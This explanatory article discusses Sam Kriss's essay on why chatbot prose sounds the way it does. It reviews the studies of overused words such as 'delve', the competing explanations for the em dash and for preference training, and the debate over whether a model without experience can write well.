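# Sam Kriss's Essay "Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?"

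## What the essay says machine prose sounds like

"Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?" is an essay by the British writer Sam Kriss on the prose style of chatbots. The New York Times Magazine published it on 3 December 2025. Kriss describes a style he thinks readers have learned to recognise, attributes it to how chatbots work, and argues that a program with no experience of the world cannot use many of the best techniques of good prose. He also thinks people are picking up the style.

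Kriss had written for the Times magazine before, in 2016, according to China Heritage's *Sam Kriss on his Zombie Era*. He also writes the newsletter Numb at the Lodge, which had more than 40,000 subscribers when The Metropolitan Review's *The Prophet and the Barbarians* profiled him. The newsletter deliberately mixes fact and invention, and his *How to read Numb at the Lodge* warns newcomers of "deeply researched essays with exactly one lie hidden inside". Nothing suggests that he did the same in the Times, but the habit is a reason to check his numbers.

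In December 2022, shortly after the launch of ChatGPT, Kriss was already arguing that more advanced AI would be less likely to produce anything of artistic worth. He misses an older GPT and praises its "impressively deadpan sense of humor" in a passage that Longreads' *Why Does A.I. Write Like That?* (2025) reproduced the day after the essay appeared. According to the same passage, its newspaper headlines included "Spiders Are Getting Smarter, and So, So Loud", and the novel he tried to write with it was called "Bonkers From My Sleeve".

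A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text. Given "once upon a", the model assigns a probability to every piece of text in its vocabulary, picks one (often the most likely, though the choice is usually partly random), adds it to the end and repeats the process. The model learns these probabilities in pretraining, the first stage of training, by predicting existing text across a very large body of writing. Rival companies use much of the same material, and *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, as examples. After pretraining alone, a model will continue almost any document in the style in which it began. In preference training, which comes later, people score the model's answers, or a second model trained to predict their scores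 does so, and engineers adjust the chatbot towards answers that score highly.

### The stock features

Many of the words and constructions that Kriss treats as signs of machine prose also appear on other readers' lists. Two of these are sentence patterns. The first, "It's not X, it's Y," rejects a description that nobody had offered and replaces it with a grander one, as when a café says of its brunch, "It's not a meal, it's a ritual." The second, the triplet, puts three parallel words or phrases in a row. *What the New York Times Gets Right (and Wrong) About AI Writing*, a post on the law blog Indisputably, summarizes the essay and names both patterns among Kriss's targets.

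Longreads introduced the essay with the first of these clues and with the em dash, the long dash that sets off part of a sentence. The dash is probably the weakest clue, since it is common in human prose from Dickens to Stephen King, as a magazine writer protests in Language Hat's *ChatGPT and the Em Dash*. Still, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told a podcast host, "Now I think we have too many," according to 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash*.

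The essay also identifies single words typical of machine prose, the best known of which is "delve". *Sam Kriss on AI Writing* (2025), a blog post that excerpts the essay at length, includes his grouping of the others by effect. "Intricate" and "tapestry" suggest complexity, while "swift", "meticulous" and "adept" suggest speed and precision. Kriss writes that chatbots also reuse names, and that when any of them is asked for a science-fiction story, the protagonist is uncannily likely to be called Elara Voss, or Kael if he is a man. He found hundreds of self-published books on Amazon featuring an Elara Voss or an Elena Voss, but none from before 2023. Most of the other examples from fiction lack such a clear before-and-after comparison.

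Kriss finds machine fiction "absolutely obsessed with ghosts", in a passage that Max Read quotes at length in *Will A.I. writing ever be good?*. He says everything in it is a shadow, a memory or a whisper, and things are quiet or softly humming for no reason given in the story. Kriss tried ChatGPT on subjects that do not invite this. A story about a party included "the soft hum of distant conversation" and trees whispering secrets. An essay about pebbles described them as carrying "the ghosts of the boulders they were" and used the word "quiet" 10 times in 759 words.

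Kriss's most public example is a short story that Altman presented in March 2025 as the work of a new model that was good at creative writing. Altman's prompt asked for a "metafictional literary short story about AI and grief". Kriss says the story runs to about 1,100 words, including "quiet", "hum", "humming", "liminal", "ghosts" and two uses of "echo". The Week (2025) gives the exact length as 1,172 words. Zvi reprinted the whole text in *They Took MY Job?*, and it contains all seven. It also has other stock features, including a dozen em dashes, a run of triplets ("no Mila, no Kai, no marigolds"), and three sentences of the "not X but Y" type, such as "not that I feel loss, but that I can never keep it".

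Seven words in 1,172 is one in 167, but that rate is hard to interpret without a human story on the same theme for comparison. The subject explains some of the words, since servers hum and a story about a program that imitates a dead man can reasonably include ghosts and echoes. The pebbles and the party are better evidence, because nothing in those requests called for quietness. The blogger nostalgebraist provided stronger evidence still by giving Altman's prompt to R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. As *Advances in AI Creative Writing* (2025) records, R1 produced a "Recursive Elegy for Miriam Voss", in which an AI wakes "to the hum of servers and the flicker of a cursor". Altman's story also opens with a humming server farm and a blinking cursor. The prompt explains the machinery in both stories, but not the surname Voss.

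### Counting "delves"

Kriss's firmest numbers concern PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. He reports that "delves" appeared in roughly one abstract in 10,000 in 2022. By 2024 its use had risen by 2,700 percent, which works out to about one abstract in 360.

The same multiple appears in the journal Science Advances, where Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, adapted a method from studies of the COVID pandemic. Those studies estimated excess deaths by comparing the deaths that occurred with the number that earlier years would have led one to expect. Kobak and colleagues did this for words. They took 15.1 million English-language abstracts from 2010 to 2024 and worked out, for each word and each year, the share of abstracts that contained it. They then projected the 2024 share from the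 two years before chatbots could have had much effect, leaving out 2023 because ChatGPT had come out in November 2022. With p for the observed share and q for the projected one, the calculation is

q = p(2022) + 2 × max(p(2022) − p(2021), 0)

and the excess ratio is r = p(2024) / q. A word that was already gaining ground gets credit for two more years of the same growth, and a word that was falling gets a flat line. For "delves", r came to 28.0.

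Kriss compares 2024 with 2022, while the study compares 2024 with a projection. The projection can't be lower than the 2022 share, so the share must have grown at least 28-fold since 2022, and Kriss's 2,700 percent is either right or a little low. An earlier version of the study put the multiple at 25, as Language Log's *Are LLMs writing PubMed articles?* reported in 2024.

A ratio can make a small increase in a rare word look large, though. By Kriss's figures, the share of abstracts with "delves" grew by about 0.27 percentage points, and more than 99 percent of abstracts in 2024 did not contain it. The more common word "potential" ran 5.2 points above its projection. A ratio of 28 was not unprecedented either, since "zika" reached 40.4 in 2017. But Kobak and colleagues had never seen this kind of word surge before. Earlier surges followed events and research topics, and consisted mostly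 of nouns. In 2024 they found 379 excess style words, two thirds of them verbs. They then measured the share of abstracts containing at least one of ten common words, such as "across", "crucial" and "insights", and found it was 13.4 percentage points higher than the trend predicted. A separate set of 291 rarer words gave a gap of 13.6 points. From the average they concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5 percent of the year's abstracts.

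The method works on the whole collection and cannot show whether a model was used to write any single abstract. It also cannot distinguish a model's "delves" from that of a scientist who has picked up the word, or identify which company's model was used.

In *Delving Into PubMed Records*, Matsui (2025) searched the same database for 135 terms that earlier studies had linked to language models and, for comparison, 84 routine medical phrases. By 2024, 103 of the 135 terms had risen markedly, "delve" most of all, with "tapestry" also near the top. Some terms were on the list because earlier researchers had already seen them rise, which makes the total less impressive. As a group, the suspect terms began to climb in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and climbed faster in 2023 and 2024. Matsui suggests that the models amplified an existing fashion. Kobak and colleagues saw no comparable surge of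 style words before ChatGPT, so the earlier rise was small compared with what followed. These findings support what Kriss says about vocabulary.

### One voice or several

ChatGPT wrote the summary on the law blog. John Lande, who writes about legal education, had recognised many of his own frustrations in the essay, and asked the chatbot to sort the essay's accurate claims from its misleading ones and draft a blog post. According to the draft, words such as "delve" and "tapestry" had been common in earlier models, but AI writing "is not monolithic", modern systems produce many styles depending on the request, and Kriss had picked extreme outputs for comic effect. Near the end, ChatGPT wrote that the useful question was not whether AI has a universal voice but whether a piece of writing "reflects judgment, clarity and purpose".

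Lande spotted the triplet. The two sentences together also form a longer version of "it's not X, it's Y". He accepted that AI has no single pattern, but found the problems more frequent than the draft implied, and "darn hard to resist". He had given ChatGPT standing instructions to avoid em dashes and buzzwords such as "align", but it often used them anyway. This is one user's experience with one product, and a bad habit in the draft does not make its argument wrong. Kriss can fairly be accused of picking examples in the case of the pebbles and the party, where he chose both the request and the output. The accusation does not apply to the PubMed counts, because Kobak and colleagues screened more than 26,000 words without deciding in advance which ones to look for. Read observes that a single short chatbot answer reads smoothly, and that the strangeness comes back only when one reads a great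 many.

Good evidence supports the claim that there are several voices. In Scientific American's *Each AI Chatbot Has Its Own Distinctive Writing Style*, the linguist Karolina Rudnicka compared hundreds of short texts about diabetes by ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. She used Burrows's Delta, a measure scholars use to settle disputed authorship. It compares how often texts use common words, and a smaller distance makes it more likely that they have the same author. A sample of ChatGPT's texts lay at 0.92 from ChatGPT's whole set and 1.49 from Gemini's. A sample of Gemini's lay at 0.84 from Gemini's whole set and 1.45 from ChatGPT's. ChatGPT used "glucose" more than twice as often as "sugar", and Gemini did the reverse. The test is a little generous because each sample was taken from the set it matched.

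Sun and colleagues avoided that problem by testing on fresh material. They collected 11,000 responses from each of five chatbots, trained a classifier on 10,000 from each, and tested it on the rest. It identified the right chatbot 97.1 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Shuffling the words in each response barely lowered its accuracy, so word choice carries much of the signal, regardless of order. Increasing the randomness with which a model picks its next word made little difference to its style. A classifier trained to distinguish five randomness settings was right 37.9 percent of the time, again compared with 20 percent for guessing. The chatbots' makers have since replaced all five of these 2024 models, and the particular quirks have surely changed.

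None of this supports the draft's stronger claim that users can get whatever style they ask for. When Sun and colleagues told four smaller models to keep to one short paragraph or to drop all formatting, the models did so, but the classifier still identified them more than 91 percent of the time. In a harder test, described in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), researchers had six models write reviews in the style of particular people and then plotted the reviews by similarity. The reviews grouped by model, although some models' reviews varied more than others'. Lande reported something similar about his instructions.

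Models' grammar differs from people's in the same direction, even when the models differ from one another. *Do LLMs Write Like Humans?*, as summarised in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), gave six models the first 500 words of human texts and had them write the next 500. The researchers then counted 66 features of grammar and rhetoric. Models that had been through the later stages of training used present participial clauses (such as "closing the door" in "she left, closing the door") two to five times as often as people did. They used nominalisations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, one and a half to two times as often. Two of OpenAI's models used "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often as people did.

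Later comparisons support the essay's description, some more strongly than others. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays people wrote with a model's help had half as many pronouns as those they wrote alone, a third more adjectives, and largely no first person. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports that models used a smaller vocabulary and repeated more phrases. They produced "one of the most" 2,787 times, compared with 870 for the human writers, though the phrase is not usually listed as a sign of machine writing. The nearest measurement of "it's not X, it's Y" comes from *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), which found more negations in scientific text by models than by people. However, it counted negations of every kind, and all the features it measured together explained only a small part of the difference between model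 and human text.

Human writing also varies, so a fair comparison has to allow for that. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) divides the gap between model and human by the ordinary gap between two consecutive passages of the same human text. Its designers add that a model whose output varied much less than human writing would also have failed to imitate it. Variation narrows in this way when models revise people's drafts. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers had several models polish or rephrase human-written texts. The texts kept their meaning but became more similar in style.

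## Why the style arises: overfitting, human ratings and formatting

Shortly after ChatGPT came out, Kriss asked it for the screenplay of a classic "Simpsons" episode to see whether it could be funny. The result wasn't, so he asked for an extremely funny episode with lots of jokes. In the new script, as he describes it in a passage quoted by *Sam Kriss on AI Writing*, Homer tickles Bart, who laughs and tickles Lisa, who laughs and tickles Marge. Kriss guesses that the model had connected both jokes and tickling with laughter, and so treated tickling as equivalent to a joke. He says newer models no longer do this, but "the same basic structure governs essentially everything they write".

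Applied to prose style, the idea is that a model learns which features go with good writing and then uses them far too often. In a passage that Read quotes, for example, Kriss says that chatbots add sensory language "presumably because it correlates with good prose".

Kriss calls this overfitting, a term that has a narrower meaning in machine learning. A model overfits when it matches its training data, including its random errors, so closely that it does worse on new data. If ten slightly inaccurate measurements lie roughly along a straight line, a curve with enough bends can pass through all ten, but it will probably predict the eleventh badly. A language model that had overfitted to "Simpsons" scripts would repeat jokes from real episodes word for word. The tickling script has nearly the opposite fault, since it resembles no episode anyone is likely to have written.

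The model optimises a stand-in for quality, which is a more accurate description than overfitting. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. Professor Synapse, replying in *by AI* to a later Kriss essay, applies the law to the stock features, arguing that people who helped train the models liked certain phrases and that training then optimised for those phrases instead of whatever had made them good. Kriss's account of the tickling is already close to this, so his mistake is mostly in calling the problem overfitting. The label affects the remedy, because more data usually helps with overfitting but doesn't fix a poor stand-in for quality.

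Kriss's account also doesn't explain why models use "delve" more often than it appears in their pretraining text. Pretraining teaches a model to match that text, so a model with no other training should use the word about as often as it appears there. Something else must raise the rate, and preference training is the obvious candidate.

### How training magnifies a slight taste

Engineers call the score that an answer earns in preference training its reward. They want high rewards, but they also want the chatbot to stay close to its earlier behaviour, because a model that chases reward without limit can end up producing high-scoring nonsense. The standard compromise subtracts a penalty for moving away from the earlier model, and a number called β sets the size of the penalty. The best possible result under that compromise is

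new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to", and one rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A large β holds the model tightly to its old habits, and a small β lets the reward dominate.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 percent of a model's answers contain a certain phrase, and that these answers receive a reward 0.2 higher than the rest. At β = 0.1, training multiplies their weight relative to the other answers by exp(2), or about 7.4, so their share rises to 0.074 / (0.074 + 0.99), about 7 percent. Halving β to 0.05 squares the factor to exp(4), or about 55, and the share rises to about 36 percent.

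An advantage of 0.2 is small. In the usual method of turning ratings into rewards, it means that raters choose the answer with the phrase 55 percent of the time. They don't have to love the phrase, or even notice it. Real training only approximates the formula, but the formula shows how a slight preference can become a conspicuous habit. Because the formula multiplies the phrase's original probability, preference training can only amplify what a model already had some tendency to write.

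Raters might well have such preferences. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* that models learn superficial tricks that impress untrained readers. His parody, "Her lips were the whispering echo of a granite conundrum", sounds literary until the reader notices that it means nothing. Raters may have too little time to notice. Nathan Lambert, who helps build the Olmo language models, points out in Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid* that companies often pay by the item for training data, which discourages the people who create it from spending longer on a richer answer.

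### The search for the source of "delve"

Two linguistic studies have examined whether preference training causes the overuse of particular words. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) searched 26.7 million PubMed abstracts for words that had become much more common between 2020 and 2024. They kept 50 whose rise, unlike that of "Omicron", had no obvious cause. They then had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from its summaries. It used 21 of the 50 words significantly more than the human authors had, including "delves", "underscores", "intricate" and "boasts".

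OpenAI does not publish its training data, so Juzek and Ward looked for the words in likely sources, such as news text and Wikipedia. ChatGPT used them far more often than any of these sources did. They then compared two versions of Meta's Llama 2, one that had only been pretrained and one that had also gone through fine-tuning and preference training. They measured how predictable a text was to each version, word by word, with lower scores for more predictable text. With the pretrained version, human abstracts scored 1.62 and ChatGPT's scored 1.63. With the fully trained version, the scores were 1.05 and 0.89. ChatGPT's writing was more predictable than human writing only after the later training, although features other than vocabulary could also have produced the gap.

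Juzek and Ward then tested people's taste directly by asking 201 participants in India to choose between two abstracts of the same paper, one with at least three of the 21 words and one with none. Across 607 usable ratings, participants slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the difference was within the range of chance. When Juzek and Ward separated out the abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, they found that participants disliked those, while the other abstracts containing the words had a tiny advantage that could easily have been chance. They suspect that some participants already associated "delve" with chatbots. Another weakness of the test was that ChatGPT had to include the words even when they didn't suit the paper, and an ill-fitting word such as "surpasses" makes an abstract read worse.

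Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, improved on this design. They had two versions of a small Llama 3.2 model, one with preference training and one without, complete 9,853 abstracts from their first halves. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the output of the version without preference training and 51.4 times in the other's. The version with preference training used 814 words significantly more often than the other did, and all but one of those words were also more frequent in its output than in the original second halves. The two versions also differ in other ways, such as instruction and safety training, so the comparison cannot completely isolate the effect of the ratings.

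To test raters' preferences, the researchers had the fully trained version write 500 abstracts from each of 50 sets of keywords. They threw out every abstract that contained one of the 21 notorious words. For 30 of the papers, they then paired the abstract that used the most of the other words the model overuses with one of about the same length that used the fewest. They recruited 400 people, 90 percent of them in Africa, because technology companies often hire raters in poorer countries where English is widely used. Nearly half failed checks on attention or speed. The rest gave 4,039 ratings and chose the abstract with more of the overused words 52.4 percent of the time.

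In Juzek and Ward's main test, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time. But that test treats every rating as independent, even though each person rated about 20 pairs. A second analysis accounted for differences between people and between abstracts, but for that one they report that the share differs from zero, when the question is whether it differs from 50 percent. Their figures put the share about one and a half standard errors above 50 percent, and a difference at least that large, in either direction, would occur by chance about one time in eight. The preference is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the headline figure makes it look.

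If the 52.4 percent preference is real, it could matter despite its size. In the formula, it is a reward advantage of about 0.1, which would raise a 1 percent habit to 2.6 percent at β = 0.1, or 6.5 percent at β = 0.05, but would not produce the more than eightyfold rise of "nuanced". Participants chose the richer abstract only 46.6 percent of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5 percent otherwise. Juzek and Ward suggest that this word, too, now puts people off. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test on its most famous examples, because few raters have never read a chatbot's prose. Their participants also earned about $15 an hour, while the workers they stood in for may earn less than $2, according to Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*. Rushed workers might rely on impressive words even more.

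### Did "delve" come from Africa?

In 2024 the investor Paul Graham posted that the word "delve" had put him off a cold pitch. Kriss writes that many of the people who objected were Nigerian, and that such words are not unusual in Nigerian English. That April, the journalist Alex Hern proposed a connection between Nigerian English and AI writing. As Willison (2024) summarises it, companies such as OpenAI hire raters in countries like Nigeria, where many people have excellent English and wages are low. On this theory, the raters rewarded the formal vocabulary they used themselves.

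In Kriss's version, models instead pick up Nigerian usage from the web, which would happen during pretraining. This explanation has the difficulty already described, because a model that matched the whole web would use "delve" at the web's average rate, Nigerians included.

Juzek and Ward's 2024 study checked a collection of national varieties of English and found none in which the 21 words were especially common. This is only weak evidence against Hern, because most of the samples contained about a million words each, and in PubMed's 2020 abstracts the four forms of "delve" together appeared about once per million. If the word is nearly as rare in ordinary English, a sample might contain one example or none. The 2025 study doesn't settle the question either, because it removed "delve" from its abstracts and had no comparison group of American or British raters.

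*Why Did LLMs Steal Our Em-Dashes?*, a student article from McGill's Office for Science and Society, objects that the African contractors mostly worked on removing sexist, racist and other harmful content, which would have given them less opportunity to influence word choice. Companies disclose too little about who rated what for outsiders to test Hern's idea, so it remains a guess.

Astral Codex Ten quotes a Kenyan writer whose version of the explanation does not depend on dialect. Pupils preparing for the primary school leaving exam memorised lists of "wow words" and learned never to write "walked" when they could write "strode purposefully", because markers gave points for vocabulary. Alexander thinks pupils and chatbots write this way for the same reason, because both are under pressure to sound clever and aim for whatever their graders reward.

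### Three explanations of the em dash

There are more theories about the em dash than about "delve". In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) traces it to Markdown, a way of formatting plain text in which a hash sign makes a heading, paired asterisks make bold type, and a hyphen starts a list item. Sites such as GitHub and Stack Overflow use Markdown, so training data contains a lot of it. The em dash has no function in Markdown, but Freeburg argues that models learn from the other dashes to mark boundaries between ideas. When asked for plain prose, a model drops the headings and bullets but keeps the em dash, which is also legitimate punctuation.

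Freeburg had twelve models write 1,000-word essays on everyday topics, with and without an instruction to write flowing prose and avoid Markdown. With the instruction, headings, bullets and bold type almost disappeared, but em dashes often remained. Freeburg then repeated the test on four of the models, adding a third condition that explicitly banned em dashes. The table shows the number of em dashes per 1,000 words.

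| Model | No restriction | No Markdown | No Markdown and no em dashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 11.51 | 8.20 | 3.86 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 8.46 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.66 | 4.75 | 1.57 |

Eight published essays by people averaged 3.23 and ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so even GPT-4.1 used dashes less often than the human writer who used them most.

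GPT-4.1's persistence under the "no Markdown" instruction proves little. The instruction did not mention dashes, and any theory would predict that some would remain. Claude Opus 4.6 is better evidence for Freeburg, because the same instruction removed 98 percent of its em dashes, as though they belonged with the headings and bullets. (The request for flowing prose may have done some of the work.)

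The comparison of a model before and after its later training is much less favourable to the theory. Freeburg could run it only on Llama 3.1, which produced four em dashes in 8,186 words before that training and none in 9,241 words after it. The earlier rate is about a seventh of the human average, so training on a lot of Markdown had not made this model use the dash unusually often. Freeburg also admits that the theory is hard to refute, because it can attribute frequent em dashes to later training amplifying the tendency and infrequent ones to later training suppressing it.

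*Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, by Sean Goedecke, suggests that models picked up the habit from old books. Goedecke says GPT-3.5 did not use em dashes, while GPT-4o used about ten times as many as its predecessor. He argues that AI companies began scanning printed books for training data between the two models. Court filings show that Anthropic started in February 2024, and Goedecke assumes that OpenAI did something similar. He thinks the scanned books were older on average than the pirated ones the companies had used before, and dash use in English prose peaked around 1860.

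The timing is suggestive, but dashes were too rare in books, even at their 1860 peak, to explain how often chatbots use them. Goedecke cites a study that puts that peak at about 0.35 percent of the word count, or 3.5 dashes per 1,000 words, against 2.5 to 2.75 in recent decades. A model trained only on books from 1860 that matched their dash rate exactly would use about a third as many as GPT-4.1. Goedecke himself also asks why chatbots would have taken the punctuation of *Moby-Dick* and nothing else.

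He also tested and rejected the idea that AI's em dashes came from African raters. In a collection of Nigerian English, em dashes amounted to only 0.022 percent of the word count, less than a tenth of the general rate.

The remaining explanation is that raters and users like prose that looks educated. Alexander calls the em dash an easy way to signal sophistication with a single character. Unusually, this explanation has testimony from inside a company. 99% Invisible reports that Altman said his team had added more em dashes because users liked them. Freeburg objects that a taste for prestige can't explain why models told to avoid formatting keep using em dashes but drop other prestigious marks, such as semicolons. But the experiments counted only em dashes and Markdown features, so no measurements support the claim about semicolons.

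Raters' taste is the best supported of the three explanations. Ordinary modern prose already contains about three em dashes per 1,000 words, and GPT-4.1 uses only three or four times as many, an increase that a mild preference can easily produce. Markdown and old books may have contributed, but neither is needed to explain the increase. Taste alone does not explain why GPT-3.5, which was also trained on human ratings, used so few em dashes. Altman's remark suggests that OpenAI later changed what it rewarded.

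### Before and after preference training

Kriss's memories of an older GPT offer a rough comparison. In the passage that Longreads reproduces, he recalls that during the months he spent on his novel, the model proposed chapter titles such as "The Wetness of the Potatoes" and "New and Ugly Injuries to the Brain". It also often broke off mid-response and produced something entirely different. OpenAI's first GPT models had pretraining but no preference training, so human ratings may have made later models less funny.

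Too much else changed between the earlier and later models to isolate the effect of human ratings. Later models were larger and learned from more text, so they predict text better and are less likely to wander between subjects. Engineers also trained them to follow instructions, and the randomness settings may have differed. Kriss remembers the best lines from months of output, much of which was presumably dull. The paired Llama models allow a much better comparison because they share their size and pretraining, but Juzek and Ward counted words and did not look for jokes.

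Lambert supports part of this explanation. He says that companies add the familiar chatbot style almost entirely after pretraining, and that models fresh from pretraining have not yet been "squashed" into it. He thinks these models can produce great writing, but not reliably.

### Whether the habits can be trained out

Individual habits can clearly be reduced. In Freeburg's main test, GPT-4.1 used 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words, while the later GPT-5.4 used 1.43, below the human average. Lamba's *The Optionality Trap* recounts Altman's announcement that ChatGPT would finally obey users who told it to avoid em dashes, which he called a "small-but-happy win". However, removing the dash does not remove the sentence structure that used it. When Professor Synapse told Claude to stop using em dashes, it kept using them at first and later switched to hyphens.

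Good prose is harder to train for because nobody has a reliable measure of it to use as a reward. Lambert adds that companies have little commercial reason to look for one. They train a model for helpfulness, clarity, honesty and many other goals, and style gets neglected. They aim at an average user, and users disagree about what good writing is, so training favors a bland voice over an unusual one that delights some users and annoys others. Companies also train models to avoid strong opinions, which Lambert thinks the best writing needs. His main example is GPT-4.5, which wrote slightly better prose than its rivals but which OpenAI soon withdrew because it was slow and too expensive to run.

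Read agrees, and compares the chatbots' tone to the smooth, knowing blurbs that magazines used to print in their front pages. Overworked editors wrote the blurbs quickly for readers who didn't mind, and there was rarely enough demand to pay for more distinctive writing.

The argument has exceptions. Lambert credits the Chinese company Moonshot AI with careful work on the writing of its Kimi K2 models, and OpenAI made the effort to train the model behind Altman's story about grief. Companies also respond when a habit becomes a public joke, as the em dash did. But Lambert doubts that any of them would give up performance in mathematics or coding for better prose. He thinks a company could build a model that writes very well by redesigning everything after pretraining, at a cost that is not outlandish, though he does not expect such a model to approach the best human writers within a few years.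 The industry is also moving towards agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, and no human will ever read most of the text they write.

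## Whether a machine without experience can write well

Lambert thinks a company could build a model that writes very well if it were willing to pay for one. If Kriss is right, money would not be enough, because a language model can't experience the world and many of the best techniques of writing depend on experience. His example comes from Virginia Woolf's novel *To the Lighthouse*, set on a Scottish island, where a character comes upon a view of the sea: "The great plateful of blue water was before her." Kriss loves the image and says AI could never have written it. No AI has stood in front of a huge view or sat down hungry to a heap of food, so none can understand how the two are alike. The passage, which Read quotes at length, amounts to this argument:

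1. An image like Woolf's joins two experiences that are alike in some way that is hard to notice.
2. Only someone who has had both experiences can find the likeness.
3. A language model has had no experiences. It has only statistical correlations between words.
4. So a language model could never have written Woolf's line, and its own sensory words, with nothing real to attach to, end up attached to abstractions.

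The argument depends mostly on step 2, which Kriss doesn't argue for. The correlations in step 3 come from the writing of people who did have the experiences, so they may already contain the likeness. English speakers "feast their eyes" on a view and "drink it in", and a program that had learned those phrases would have some way to connect the sea with a plate, though perhaps a poor one. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025) cites research in which language models did worse with words and metaphors that depend on the body and the senses.

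A model picks its words partly at random, so it could eventually produce almost any sentence, including Woolf's. When Kriss says "never," he presumably means that a model could write her sentence only by luck, without any way to tell that "plateful" was better than the alternatives.

### The taste of almost-Friday

The evidence for the last step comes from the story about AI and grief that Altman presented, in which Thursday is a day "that tastes of almost-Friday", sorrow tastes of metal, and mourning is blue. Kriss calls this a cheap effect when people use it and says AIs "can't really write any other way".

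Some of these examples look better in the full text, which Zvi reprinted. The narrator is a language model and admits that it has no kitchen and no sense of smell. It describes what engineers removed from it, including "the latent connections between sorrow and the taste of metal", and says mourning is blue "in my corpus", meaning in the text it learned from. A narrator like this has a good reason to attach tastes and colours to abstractions. That reason doesn't justify "Almost-Friday", which tells the reader only that Thursday comes before Friday.

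The story also contains the kind of images Kriss says models can't write. The November sea "turned the sky to glass", and a server room smells "like coffee spilled on electronics". The first image is well worn, but both compare one physical thing with another. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called the story "obvious slop", while the software writer Patrick McKenzie found it moving and admired the sentence "They don't tell you what they take", which has no sensory language.

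### Three different claims

Kriss's argument can slide between three claims: that models write such images badly now, that they can't write good ones, and that an image with no experience behind it is worth less even if the words are the same.

Whether models write well now is the easiest question to test. Researchers can show good readers passages by current models and by people, hide who wrote which, and ask which are better. It is much harder to establish that a machine without experience can never write well, because a later model might do so however many bad passages earlier models have written. A few good images that a model had found for itself would refute the claim. The worth of the writing does not depend on the words, so a test that hides the author can't measure it. Evidence about worth would have to come from readers who know who wrote each passage, and even that would only show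 what they value, which may differ from what they ought to value.

### Replies to Kriss

Read doubts that a lack of contact with the world produces the bad imagery. He thinks it is just as likely that chatbots overuse such imagery because it impresses people who read quickly, and companies train for whatever impresses. A defender of Kriss can accept that this explains why the images are so common and still say that a model can't produce better ones. But only Read's explanation implies that a change in training should remove the habit without giving the model any experience.

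Read compares A.I. writing with the smooth short items at the front of magazines. The same industry also published the New Journalism and "Eichmann in Jerusalem", Hannah Arendt's report on the trial of a Nazi official, although Read thinks commercial need had little to do with it. Dull average output therefore doesn't prove that a system can't produce anything better. Kriss's defender can reply that Arendt attended the trial in Jerusalem. Magazines got some of their best work by sending people to see things, which a chatbot can't do.

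The critic Henry Oliver, in *Is it unliterary to oppose AI?*, grants that AI is not good at literary writing at present, but thinks that to say it never will be is "claiming too much". He wants to separate what AI can do from what AI writing means socially, and he finds it odd that literary people, who ought to be comfortable with uncertainty, agree so completely on this question. In Kriss's defence, his argument applies to future models too, since a larger model trained on more text would still have no experience of eating dinner. That is a fair answer to anyone who merely points to progress, but it relies entirely on step 2. Many models now also learn from pictures, so Kriss's description of them as knowing only words is out of date, though learning from a photograph of a meal still doesn't give a model the experience of hunger.

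Another common reply is that people write well about things they know only from reading. Woolf herself set *To the Lighthouse* on Skye years before she first went there. But she had spent her childhood summers by the sea in Cornwall, and a defender would say, roughly, that in every such case the writer draws on familiar places to describe an unfamiliar one, and that a model has no familiar places to draw on. This is a good answer, but it weakens step 2, because a writer now needs only some related experience instead of both the experiences in the image. Kriss would have to say how much related experience is enough.

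The novelist Christopher Sorrentino describes a more awkward case in *How LLMs Set My Fiction Free*, published in The Yale Review. He makes stories out of machine-generated text instead of "real life", and often prefers primitive models for their odd results. While he was writing one story of about twenty pages, his exchanges with GPT-2 filled more than eighty. The model introduced a man called Lance, whom Sorrentino had never mentioned, and Sorrentino made Lance's absence central to the story. A program without experience supplied the material, and Sorrentino recognised what was worth keeping and revised it. Kriss can count the result as human writing, but he would then be making the narrower claim that a model can't separate its good inventions from its bad ones.

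### What readers chose

Earlier research mostly supports Kriss's low opinion of current machine writing. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) summarises an experiment in which professional writers assessed stories for creativity. Stories by language models passed three to ten times fewer tests than stories by successful authors. *Fabula* (2026) lists writers' complaints about machine fiction, such as clichés and missing subtext, but adds that newer models seem to be improving.

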